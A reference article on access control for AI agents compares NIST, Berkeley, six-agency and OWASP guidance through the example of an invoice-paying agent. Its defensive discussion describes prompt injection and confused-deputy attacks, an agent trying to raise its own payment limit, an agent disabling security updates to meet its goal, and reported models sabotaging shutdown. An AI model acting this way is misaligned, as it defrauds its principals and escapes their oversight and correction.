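# Authorisation and access control for AI agents in standards and risk frameworks

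## What authorisation is, and what changes when an AI agent asks for access

Authorisation determines what a person or program may do once a system has identified them. Access control is broader and includes both the rules and the software that applies them. Both developed with the first computers that many people shared. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose vocabulary the field still uses, gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list. The computer has to limit each agent to the actions he is allowed to take.

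The airline knows in advance what a boarding agent will do. But an AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Its owner supplies a goal and the agent picks the steps, so whoever grants it access cannot list beforehand what it will do with that access. The United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still treats this as an open question. In the draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how an organisation can give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict which actions the task will require.

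Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to pay three overdue invoices from one supplier, each for 1,400 dollars. The agent has permission to read a mailbox and invoices, and to make payments of up to 10,000 dollars each. The manager and her company are the agent's principal, the party it acts for (security documents also use the word for any account that holds permissions). Her task requires only three payments to one known bank account, but the agent's permissions allow any number of payments of up to 10,000 dollars each to anyone.

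### One request in four steps

When the agent asks the company's payment service to send 1,400 dollars, the service handles the request in four steps. It first reads the name on the request, here the accounts agent's (identification). It then checks proof of that name (authentication), which for a program is usually a cryptographic credential, where a person might type a password. Next, it decides whether the accounts agent may make this payment (authorisation). Finally, it sends the money or refuses to (enforcement).

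Engineers often give the last two steps to separate components. A policy decision point returns "permit" or "deny". A policy enforcement point intercepts the request, gets a decision from the decision point and enforces it. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a guard at its door. Checking identity doesn't establish whether a request serves a good purpose, so an agent with valid credentials can still send money to a thief.

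Stripped of its machinery, the authorisation step is a function with four inputs and two possible values:

*decision*(subject, action, resource, context) → permit or deny

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) uses this form for messages between enforcement points and decision points. The subject is the user or program whose access is in question, the action is the type of access, and the resource is its target. An optional context describes the circumstances, such as the time of day. The answer is true or false, and an error in evaluating a request counts as false. For the first invoice, the subject is the accounts agent, the action is a payment with the amount and payee as properties, and the resource is the company's bank account.

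A decision point can use only the information it receives. Gazitt and colleagues point out that many authorisation systems retain no information between requests and rely on the enforcement point to pass in every fact that the rule needs. If the decision point receives the amount but not the payee, it can apply the 10,000-dollar ceiling and little else. If it receives both but no record of earlier payments, it will permit payment of the same invoice twice. The required fields also omit the reason for the request. An organisation can add a reason as an extra property, but someone then has to vouch that it is true.

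### How organisations write the rule

Role-based access control groups permissions into roles and assigns those roles to people. An AI agent given the accounts clerk role could therefore do whatever the company lets its clerks do. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the model in 1992, according to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, and a version of it became an American national standard in 2004.

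In attribute-based access control, the rule tests properties. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a draft for United States federal agencies (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2013), gives the example of a rule that lets every nurse practitioner in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins the department later gains access without anyone editing the rule. The final version (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines the properties as those of the subject, the object, the requested operation and, in some cases, the environment.

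A capability works like a ticket that nobody can forge. Presenting it proves the holder's right to access the object it names, so the system doesn't need to check a list of approved users.

OAuth scopes limit what one service can do on another on a person's behalf. In an example from *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a user lets a printing service fetch her photographs from a photo-sharing site without giving it her password. The printing service receives an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope (the range of access it covers) and a lifetime. An agent can use such a token too, though what the token should contain is a separate question.

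Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder apply under any of these models. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions the job needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, and that designers distrust any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one needs closer examination.

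The invoice agent's permissions already breach least privilege, because no payment in the task exceeds 1,400 dollars. A tighter grant would be easy to write, since the manager knows the amounts. If she had said "pay whatever we owe this supplier", the amounts would have been known only after the agent had read the mailbox. Specialists disagree about whether the older access control models can handle that case.

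### Where the check sits in the agent's loop

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The surrounding software, called the runtime or framework, turns some of that text into actions. For the invoice task, the loop runs as follows.

1. The manager's instruction goes to the model, along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the tools that the model may call.
2. The runtime adds context, such as the messages in the mailbox, the text of the invoices and the results of earlier steps.
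3. The model produces its output. This is either a final reply or a proposed tool call, for instance a payment of 1,400 dollars to a stated account.
4. The access check takes place here, after the model has proposed the call and before anything has happened. The enforcement point sends the details to the decision point and waits for the answer.
5. If the answer is "permit", the tool runs with the agent's credentials and the money moves.
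6. The runtime adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output.

The tests in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) let such a loop run for up to ten rounds per task. Each round can bring in material that nobody had seen when the manager gave her instruction.

A runtime works without the access check, so developers can easily leave it out or mistake something weaker for it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes exposing a tool from authorising a particular call. Putting a payment tool on the model's list enables the agent to make payments, but doesn't settle whether it may make a particular payment, in a given amount and to a given account. Checking the request's format doesn't settle this either, because a thief's account number would pass the same check as a supplier's.

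The check also has to sit outside the model. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) gives the reason: "If the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents, but the argument doesn't depend on its product. A prompt that tells the model never to pay a new account is just more text in the context, and the model may follow text an attacker has added instead.

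### Why the requests are hard to predict

A written access rule is as predictable as any other ordinary software, but which proposals will reach it is uncertain. The word "non-deterministic" covers several sources of this uncertainty, though they call for different remedies.

Sampling is the most familiar reason that two runs of the same task differ. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by a weighted random draw that a setting called temperature controls. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the model should, in theory, always choose the likeliest token and so produce the same output every time. Above zero, small chances of a different choice accumulate over a long task. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), if a run contains *L* sampled decisions, and the probability that a decision comes out the same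 way twice is never above *κ*, then two runs agree on every decision with a probability of at most *κ*<sup>*L*</sup>. For fifty decisions and a *κ* of 0.95, that is about 8 percent. This bound overstates the problem for the finance manager, because it counts differences that don't matter to her, such as the order in which the agent opens her emails, even if the agent pays the right three invoices.

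Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove the variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each agent through the same tests ten times and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst scores, with no less spread at temperature zero. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a test of 1,540 questions six times at that setting and counted between 1,199 and 1,212 correct answers. It attributed the difference partly to how the hosting service runs the model. *ContractBench* (2026) found more consistent results when its tests also fixed the clock and every source of randomness in the environment. Of 733 pairings of a model with a task, 86.6 percent came out the same in all three runs, and most of the remaining variation came from eight tasks, mainly ones that depended on timing. Sampling therefore does make agents less predictable, but engineers can measure its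 effect and, in a controlled setting, greatly reduce it.

The context is harder to control. Tuesday's mailbox differs from Monday's because the supplier has sent a reminder or a credit note has arrived against one of the invoices. Even a model that always gave the same output for the same input would receive different input on Tuesday and might propose a different payment. To keep this effect out of its measurements, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input.

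A goal such as "pay the overdue invoices" creates another kind of uncertainty because it leaves unclear which invoices to pay. An invoice due today may or may not count as overdue, and the company may be disputing one of the three. A clerk would know the office's usual practice or ask, but the agent may act on one interpretation without checking, and the manager may not find out which until the payments appear on the bank statement.

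Hostile input is the source of wrong requests that matters most for access control, because someone is deliberately trying to cause them. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the agent's input, such as an email or web page, that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests on 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60 percent of trials on average, the 15 flagship models in 19 percent, and one flagship model never did. The tests ran in a sandbox, so these rates don't measure real losses. They do show that repeatability is no protection, because a model at temperature zero could pay the attacker every time.

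### Three kinds of unauthorised action

Saltzer and Schroeder call a use of information unauthorised when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls it, "possibly even contrary to the constraints supposedly enforced by the system". By this definition, an act can be unauthorised even if the system allows it. The invoice agent can go wrong in this way or by conflicting with the system's constraints. The three categories that follow are this reference's own and don't come from any standard.

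An action can be permitted but unintended. The supplier resends one of the three invoices under a new number, and the agent pays it again. The decision point returns "permit" because the amount is below the ceiling and the account is the right one. No attacker is involved, and the mistake may come from an unlucky sample, a mailbox that changed overnight or an instruction that didn't cover duplicates.

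An outsider can also induce the agent to take a permitted action. Someone posing as the supplier emails that its bank details have changed, and the agent pays 1,400 dollars into the new account. The answer is again "permit", because the permissions don't specify payees. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. Dantuluri and Sundi list this first among threats to agents. Unlike the duplicate, the diverted payment is the work of an attacker who can reword the email until it succeeds, so a low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that the agent will resist such attacks.

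Finally, an action can fall outside the agent's permissions. The agent finds a fourth invoice, for 12,500 dollars, and tries to raise its own payment limit. It has no permission to do this, so a working check denies the request. The attempt still counts as an unauthorised action, and the refusal leaves a record that can alert the company, whereas the duplicate and the diverted payment both look like normal business. Such an attempt belongs in this category even if an outsider provoked it, because the check can stop it regardless of who was behind it.

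Whether an action is within the agent's permissions depends on how the company wrote them. If the company had limited the agent to the supplier's account on file, the check would have refused the payment to the new account. The duplicate payment is harder to catch. A cap of 4,200 dollars on the total would block a fourth payment, but if the agent paid the duplicate before the last genuine invoice, the check would allow the duplicate and refuse the invoice the company owed.

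## How risk profiles describe unauthorised actions by agents

A risk profile applies a general risk framework to one kind of system or use. NIST has drawn up two that are relevant to agents. A research centre in California, six national cyber security agencies and an open-source security community have published guidance specifically on agents. All of these profiles and guidance documents are voluntary. Their advice on handling an agent that tries to exceed its permissions is largely consistent. They offer much less advice on cases like the duplicate invoice, where an agent stays within its permissions but still does something nobody wanted.

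### From chatbots to agents in NIST's profiles

NIST published its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024. The profile adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to governing and measuring the risks of AI systems, to models that generate text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks, including confabulation (false statements made with confidence) and weaknesses in information security. The information security section covers prompt injection, including the indirect form, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the application will later retrieve. None of the twelve risks is an agent taking an action it shouldn't. The typical product at the time was a chatbot, whose mistakes did harm mainly when a person believed them.

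*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) compares the profile with other governance frameworks and rates it as strong on continuous monitoring and on risk measures across a system's life. An organisation that follows the profile still has to design its own register of agents, policy enforcement, a way to remove an agent's access when it is retired, and guardrails (automatic limits on an agent's behaviour while it runs). The company with the invoice agent would therefore have to design every control that determines whether a payment goes out.

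NIST's second profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the subject. It starts from the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, and adds what each outcome requires when an organisation secures its own AI systems, uses AI for defence, or faces attackers who use AI. Each of these three areas gets a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3. Staff at NIST and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, wrote the profile, which is still a preliminary draft. NIST opened it for comment from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026, and a formal public draft was to follow. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarises a workshop that NIST held in January to gather views for the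 next version. Organisations can take ideas from the draft, but they can't yet be held to its wording.

The draft bases its view of the problem on the Cybersecurity Framework, whose access control outcome is that only authorised users, services and hardware can access an asset. A failure therefore means unauthorised access, such as a stranger getting into the payment service or an agent opening a ledger it has no permission to read. This doesn't obviously include an agent paying an invoice twice, because the agent was authorised to use the account.

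Megas and colleagues advise organisations to treat AI systems separately from everything else on the network, with their own permissions and authorisation policies, and to give an agent only the permissions its role requires. They give this advice priority 1 for anyone securing an AI system. They reason that AI systems "may need a new set of policies" because they interact in complex and unpredictable ways. The entry doesn't describe those policies, but refers readers to NIST's general catalogue of security controls and to outside guidance. NIST is preparing separate control overlays with the practical detail.

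Another entry notes that language models and agents may have access to data or tools that their user would not normally have, which makes a confused deputy possible. Its remedy is to bind each agent's identity to its credentials with cryptographic signatures and mutual authentication, in which both sides of a connection prove who they are. That would stop an impostor from posing as the accounts agent, but it wouldn't stop a forged email from misleading the real one.

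Some of the draft's most specific advice concerns cyber defence agents. It recommends that organisations apply the same security precautions to these agents as to privileged human users, review their privileges periodically, and bind AI services "in context and time" so that they can't do more than intended. An accounting agent that can make payments seems to need the same treatment, and the draft gives no reason to limit it to cyber defence agents. Megas and colleagues also suggest that organisations plan in advance how to reduce a model's access to data, tools or networks during an incident.

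### The Berkeley profile and the untrusted agent

Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. Like AI 600-1, it extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, though NIST didn't commission or adopt it. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a trade-press account, often calls the profile's recommendations "mandates", but a university centre can't oblige companies to follow them. The profile's terms are most likely to become binding through contracts. Madkour and colleagues advise businesses that buy agents to write safeguards into the purchase contract and to require the seller to disclose how autonomous the agent is.

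That disclosure uses six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person controls the system directly, to L5, where the system acts with full autonomy while the user observes. Systems at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permission management, on the principle that oversight should grow with the degree of agency.

The levels measure how much an agent does without asking, not how much it has the power to do. An L5 agent that can only read the supplier mailbox can't lose the company's money, though it might leak the emails. A less autonomous agent with the 10,000-dollar payment permission can lose money if the person who approves its payments does so too quickly. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* describes a scheme that rates agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, meaning how far an agent can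 change its surroundings, is the closest of these to permissions. A company that sorted its agents by autonomy alone could put its strictest controls on the wrong agents.

Madkour and colleagues place the gravest unauthorised actions under loss of control, their most severe risk category. This category includes agents that act faster than monitors can respond and agents that undermine shutdown, rollback or containment. It also includes self-proliferation, in which agents operate independently and obtain resources to extend their influence. An agent that acquires computing power, money or access without permission therefore breaks an access rule and could also use what it acquired to escape oversight later.

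When the invoice agent tries to raise its own payment limit, an ordinary access check denies the request and the agent carries on working. The profile, as PPC Land reports it, instead calls for an emergency shutdown, partial or complete depending on severity, when an agent accesses systems or data outside its authorised scope. Other triggers can restrict particular capabilities or authorisations while the agent keeps running. The company should also receive automatic alerts about unauthorised access and unauthorised decision-making. The decision-making alert could in principle cover a payment that the agent's permissions allow but that nobody had authorised it to decide on, though the software would need a rule for distinguishing such payments from routine ones.

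The profile's most distinctive recommendation is to treat an agent as untrusted when its owner can't see enough of its reasoning to rely on it. Such an agent should run in a sandbox (an isolated environment), under close monitoring, with containment that prevents unobserved effects on the outside world. Madkour and colleagues take the idea from research on "AI control", meaning ways to use a capable model safely even if it might work against its operators. They cite evidence that advanced models can resist shutdown and act to preserve themselves, and conclude that the owner's safety shouldn't depend on the agent's good behaviour, though they don't assume that agents are malicious.

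An evaluator following the profile checks the deterministic protections outside the model before testing how well the model resists prompt injection. This order fits the argument that a hijacked model can't guard its own access. The profile also applies least privilege to tools and sensitive data, calls for secure delegation, and recommends splitting complex tasks so that one compromised agent can do only limited harm. Under the profile, agents shouldn't publish or send anything to outsiders without human approval, and a separate mechanism should check their plans before they carry them out.

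For lower-stakes work, Madkour and colleagues also allow "guardian agents", AI systems that supervise other agents in real time. A guardian can keep up with an agent that no person could follow, but because it is also a model that reads text, an attacker may be able to mislead it too. Madkour and colleagues concede that many techniques for measuring these risks remain underdeveloped.

### Whether the Berkeley controls assume a fixed scope

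Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for the risks of agents but objects to most of its controls. The post recommends as a remedy the AI Life Cycle Core Principles, a competing catalogue of 48 controls by the same author.

The post's main objection is that the profile's autonomy levels, role-based permissions and least privilege work only if somebody can define the agent's scope before deployment. Agents choose tools, ask for permissions and delegate tasks in ways that nobody specified in advance. Madkour and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe how an agent's scope can expand and contract with its objectives. The post's author concludes that the profile's controls depend on an assumption that Madkour and colleagues have already given up.

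The profile recommends human checkpoints after a set number of calls to other software, or a set period without supervision. The author also argues that the agent may already have made the decisions that matter by then. Shutdown may come too late as well, because the agent could already have passed tasks and keys to other agents, and stopping the first agent doesn't recall the others.

The charge that the profile only reviews actions afterwards is too strong. PPC Land describes three controls that can stop an action before it happens: checks on an agent's plan before execution, human approval before external communication, and mandatory review of high-risk or anomalous actions. Even the post's own summary includes a checkpoint for requests outside a predefined scope, which can operate when the agent makes the request. PPC Land counts 67 pages in the profile and Stanford Law School counts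 55, so they may have been describing different versions, but the difference in length doesn't explain the disagreement about this checkpoint.

The objection about scope is stronger, because a checkpoint for requests outside the predefined scope needs a predefined scope, and a plan check needs something to compare the plan with. Suppose the manager tells the agent to pay whatever the company owes a supplier. A plan to pay four invoices looks acceptable unless the checking software has information showing that the fourth is the first one under a new number. PPC Land's account of the profile doesn't explain how to supply that information.

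But the rival catalogue shares the problem that the post identifies in the Berkeley profile, because somebody must still decide in advance which actions are approved. One of its controls, the Safe-Action Filter, enforces lists of allowed actions and blocks prohibited ones. Another, the Shadow-Mode Pre-Execution Check, simulates the agent's intended action and blocks it if it doesn't match an approved one. The post presents both as controls that don't assume a static scope. They do test each action when the agent proposes it, which is better than relying on a permission that the company set once and never reviewed.

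The profile only partly addresses agents that resist shutdown. The post reports that Madkour and colleagues cite tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100, and criticises them for not explaining how a shutdown control would survive such an agent. Treating the agent as untrusted partly answers this objection, because a switch outside the sandbox works whatever the agent is trying to do, provided the agent can't reach it. The objection still holds for authority that a stopped agent has already passed on, which the measures in PPC Land's account don't clearly cover.

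### What the six agencies count as a risk

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, is the joint work of six government agencies: the directorate's cyber security centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is for government, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It imposes no duties, and a disclaimer describes it as general material that readers shouldn't take as legal advice.

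The agencies say at the start that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Read literally, this would rule out an agent that can send 10,000 dollars to anyone. Yet the same guidance explains how to control high-stakes actions and notes that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The conclusion relaxes the limit, advising organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and extend an agent's access gradually. An organisation might also decide not to use an agent. For repetitive work of little value, the agencies suggest considering whether to reduce or drop the process.

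They sort the risks into five classes:

- Privilege risks come from the access that an agent holds, and include theft of its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices during set-up, such as permissions that the system checks only once.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts unexpectedly, whether by misreading its goal or because someone has manipulated it.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one failure can spread.
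- Accountability risks make it hard to establish what caused an action and who answers for it.

These classes describe where a failure comes from. The guidance has no single definition of an unauthorised action, and examples appear in several classes.

A procurement scenario illustrates the privilege risks. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which let the attacker change contracts and approve payments. Nothing raises an alarm, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions carry a trusted agent's identity.

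The agencies call this a confused deputy, but the scenario contains two attacks that need different defences. In the first, the attacker takes over a tool and gains whatever access comes with it. Separate credentials for each tool would limit that access. In the second, the attacker sends carefully worded requests and the agent carries them out with its own authority. Separate credentials wouldn't help, because the agent itself makes the call, so the company would need to check whose request the agent is serving.

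The guidance also uses "privilege compromise" broadly, to cover any agent that gains more access rights than its function needs, including through careless set-up or an inherited role. One example is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. By this definition, the invoice agent's privileges are compromised before it has paid anything.

Another scenario involves stale permissions. A company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account details. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing that component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, so it can call sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents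 that handle billing and refunds, because the company hasn't separated the agents properly.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which predates AI agents, advises against reusing an earlier permission check. Doing so is just as wrong in ordinary software, but it is more dangerous with agents because permissions granted at start-up are set before anyone knows which functions the task will involve.

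In both scenarios an attacker has broken into part of the system. The behaviour risks include cases in which every component works as designed. In one, an agent that installs security updates has permission to write anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The access check evidently covered the agent's permissions but not the insider's. Limiting write access to the folders that updates need would also have prevented the agent from deleting the logs.

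Another agent, whose goal is to keep a server running, disables security updates because they cause restarts. The action serves the stated goal, and no attacker is involved. The guidance treats this as specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. Of the agencies' examples, this one is closest to the permitted but unintended payment.

The agencies also note that identical prompts can lead to different actions. They list this among the accountability risks because it makes an action harder to reproduce and explain.

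### What the agencies ask organisations to do

The guidance divides its recommendations among the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. Its recommendations on access begin with identity, and say that developers should give each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The operator should keep a trusted register of agents, periodically compare it with the agents running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Before every privileged call, the agent should supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity and prove, through attestation, that it is running the expected, unmodified code.

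These measures would hinder an impostor or an attacker using an old stolen key. They are weaker against prompt injection, which can change what an agent does without changing its identity or code.

Under the recommendations on privilege, an agent should have access only to the exact resources and operations its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. Its credentials should expire when the task ends, and high-impact actions should require credentials that the system issues only at the moment of use. If a sub-task needs more access, the extra rights should end with the sub-task. A central policy decision point should verify identity and authorisation for each request, which would close the gap in the support-ticket scenario.

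The agencies also forbid agents to change their own privileges. If the system enforces this rule separately, the invoice agent could not raise its payment limit even if someone had given it access to the settings by mistake. Any delegation that nobody has approved in advance needs an explicit expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

The guidance also requires a person to approve high-impact actions in advance. System designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Requests to delete logs wait until someone has reviewed them, which directly addresses the case of the insider and the firewall. Under the guidance, agreement among several agents is enough for moderate-stakes actions, while high-stakes actions also need a person's agreement. Agreement among agents is less reliable if they run on the same model and read the same forged email, since they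 may all make the same mistake.

The agencies want operators to manage agents' identities by role, but they warn elsewhere that static role checks don't account for the context of a changing task. Operators can follow both pieces of advice if the role sets the maximum access and the decision point applies a narrower rule to each request. The guidance doesn't specify which facts that rule should use. It also doesn't explain how to determine the minimum access for a task whose steps aren't yet known, the question NIST put to the public in its concept paper on agent identity.

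Other recommendations address actions that are permitted but unintended. The agencies advise organisations to state what the agent must not do, compare its current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts, and use a second agent to check new tasks against policy. A rule against paying any invoice twice is an example of the first, and would work if the company had anticipated duplicates and given the software a way to recognise them. The agencies give no measurements of how well any of their controls work. They say that methods for evaluating agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and reflect real conditions only partly, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible".

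### OWASP's list, and a draft that NIST didn't write

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is best known for ranked lists of common software weaknesses. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, drew on more than a year of work and over 100 contributors from research, industry and security suppliers (OWASP, 2025). The list is meant to raise awareness and compliance is voluntary, but it does influence other guidance. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work on AI as a source for organisations modelling threats to their agents.

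OWASP has a separate entry for identity and privilege abuse, ASI03, which covers attacks that exploit the trust between agents and the authority they pass on. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes several versions. An agent may inherit all of another's access when it needs only part. An attacker may register a fake agent under a name such as "Admin Helper" and exploit the trust that name attracts. One agent may also become another's confused deputy. The defences include credentials that cover one task for a limited time, authorisation of each action, and signed statements of intent that prevent anyone from using a token out of context. PointGuard AI sells controls of this kind, but the statement of intent is still a notable addition because it adds some evidence of why the agent is making the request to the access check.

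A separate entry, ASI02, covers the misuse of legitimate tools. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. The agent was allowed to send email, so its permissions alone wouldn't have prevented this. ASI02 also covers harm from an ambiguous instruction with no attacker involved, such as a manager's request that doesn't say what counts as overdue. The last entry, ASI10, covers rogue agents, which Astrix's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 just dropped* describes as compromised or misaligned agents that depart from their intended behaviour.

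The entries in the list overlap. Using a forged email to make an agent divert a payment is both misuse of a legitimate tool and abuse of the agent's privileges by someone who has no privileges of their own. A security team can use the list to check that it has considered each danger, but would have trouble using it to count incidents.

The "NIST AI RMF: Agentic Profile" of March 2026 is a draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and not a NIST document. A reader who sees only the title could easily mistake it for federal guidance. The alliance built on NIST's framework, as the Berkeley centre did, but that gives its draft no official standing. Auditors' tools have begun to use it anyway. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for audits, correctly attributes the draft and names it and the OWASP list among the strongest supports for its category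 on agents.

The table sets the other documents against the three kinds of unauthorised action in the invoice example.

| Document | Permitted but unintended | Permitted, but induced by an outsider | Outside the agent's permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile, 2024 | Continuous monitoring of the system | Prompt injection, as a risk to information security | Policy enforcement left to each organisation |
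| Draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues | New permission policies for unpredictable systems, without their content | Least privilege; warning that agents may have access their users lack | Separate permissions and traceable identities for AI systems |
| Berkeley profile, as PPC Land reports it | Plan checks before execution; alerts about unauthorised decisions | Least privilege for tools; tests of resistance to prompt injection | Alerts and emergency shutdown; sandboxes for untrusted agents |
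| Six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Explicit prohibitions; comparison with approved objectives; human approval | Short-lived credentials; input filters; human approval | A decision on each request; no changes by agents to their own privileges |
| OWASP list, as PointGuard AI and Palo Alto Networks describe it | Tool misuse through ambiguous instructions (ASI02) | Tool misuse through injection (ASI02); confused deputies (ASI03) | Inherited or falsely obtained privileges (ASI03) |

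## Whether existing authorisation models fit a probabilistic agent

Companies controlled access with roles, attributes and scopes long before language-model agents existed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the AI company Perplexity's response to a NIST request for information, argue that agents change core assumptions about where authority ends and how predictably software runs. The case that the older models no longer fit consists of four separate claims, about plans, purposes, combinations of actions and the passage of time. Zhou and Zhang (2026), two researchers at East China Normal University, cover all four most fully in their November survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*.

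### A grant fixed in advance

The agent could carry out the finance manager's open-ended instruction to "pay whatever we owe this supplier" in at least three ways, each of which needs different permissions.

| Plan | Permissions the plan needs |
|---|---|
| Pay what the supplier's latest emailed statement lists | mailbox, payment |
| Compare the invoices with the company's ledger and pay the difference | invoices, ledger, payment |
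| Send scanned invoices to an outside service that reads them, then pay the total | invoices, outside transfer, payment |

Let *G* be the set of permissions the manager has granted and *A*(*π*) the set that plan *π* needs. A plan can run only if the grant includes everything it needs, or *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*. To keep all three plans available, the manager has to grant all five permissions. If the agent then follows the emailed statement, it uses two of them, and the other three remain open to misuse through a mistake or an attack. If she grants only what the plans have in common, the agent can make payments but can't read anything, so no plan can run. She could instead guess that the agent will use the statement, and grant only the mailbox and payment permissions. The agent then can't check the ledger, the record most likely to show that the company has already paid an invoice.

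Trimming the grant to fit the agent's chosen plan doesn't fully solve this. The third plan needs permission to send documents outside the company, so a program that looked for the smallest set of permissions for that plan would include it. But the second plan does the same job without the disclosure. Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to begin when the agent chooses a plan. Their planner would look for a plan that does the job well enough and fits the existing grant. With a grant covering the mailbox, invoices, ledger and payment, it could use either of the first two plans. If no such plan exists, it can request a specific extra permission, offer a more limited result or ask what the manager meant.

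An agent may have to look at the invoices before it can tell which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first and the chosen plan afterwards. The manager could start with read-only access, which avoids the risk of losing money but still exposes the mailbox. There may also be no least intrusive plan. For example, one plan may read sensitive files inside the company while another sends less sensitive files to an outsider, and someone has to decide which is worse.

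Many products don't let users grant narrow access. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes an access control framework for agents, gives the example of a user who wants an agent to add one event to her calendar. She must grant access to the entire calendar interface, which also lets the agent read or change her other events. The limitation is in the product, since an attribute-based rule could restrict the agent to creating one event on one day.

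### What a permission is for

In a comment on *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on identity for AI agents, a reader objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. Paying a duplicate invoice is an example, since the same permission covers both the genuine payment and the repeat.

Sometimes an organisation can turn a purpose into a limit, and then loses the limit on the way to the software that enforces it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy correctly records both the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this is that every effect the credentials and checks allow must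 also be one that the approved policy allows:

*effects allowed by the implementation* ⊆ *effects allowed by the policy*

An implementation that blocks more than the policy requires prevents some useful work but is still safe. One that allows delivery to Bob violates the condition, even though the credential is genuine.

A purpose such as "pay only what we really owe" can't be reduced to a limit on payee and amount, because what the company owes depends on whether the goods arrived and whether it disputes the bill. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites an industry study in which only 37 percent of organisations had controls that tie an agent's access to a stated purpose, and 90 percent of government organisations lacked them. The figures don't measure how well these controls work.

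Information that helps an agent make a decision may come from a source with no authority over that decision. If the policy allows the agent to write to the partner company's contact, the agent can use a trusted directory to establish that the contact is Alice. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would require a wider grant, which only someone entitled to widen the grant can approve. The forged email about new bank details also comes from a source without the necessary authority. Zhou and Zhang point out that restricting the format of the answer doesn't help, because a single "yes" from the wrong source can release confidential data.

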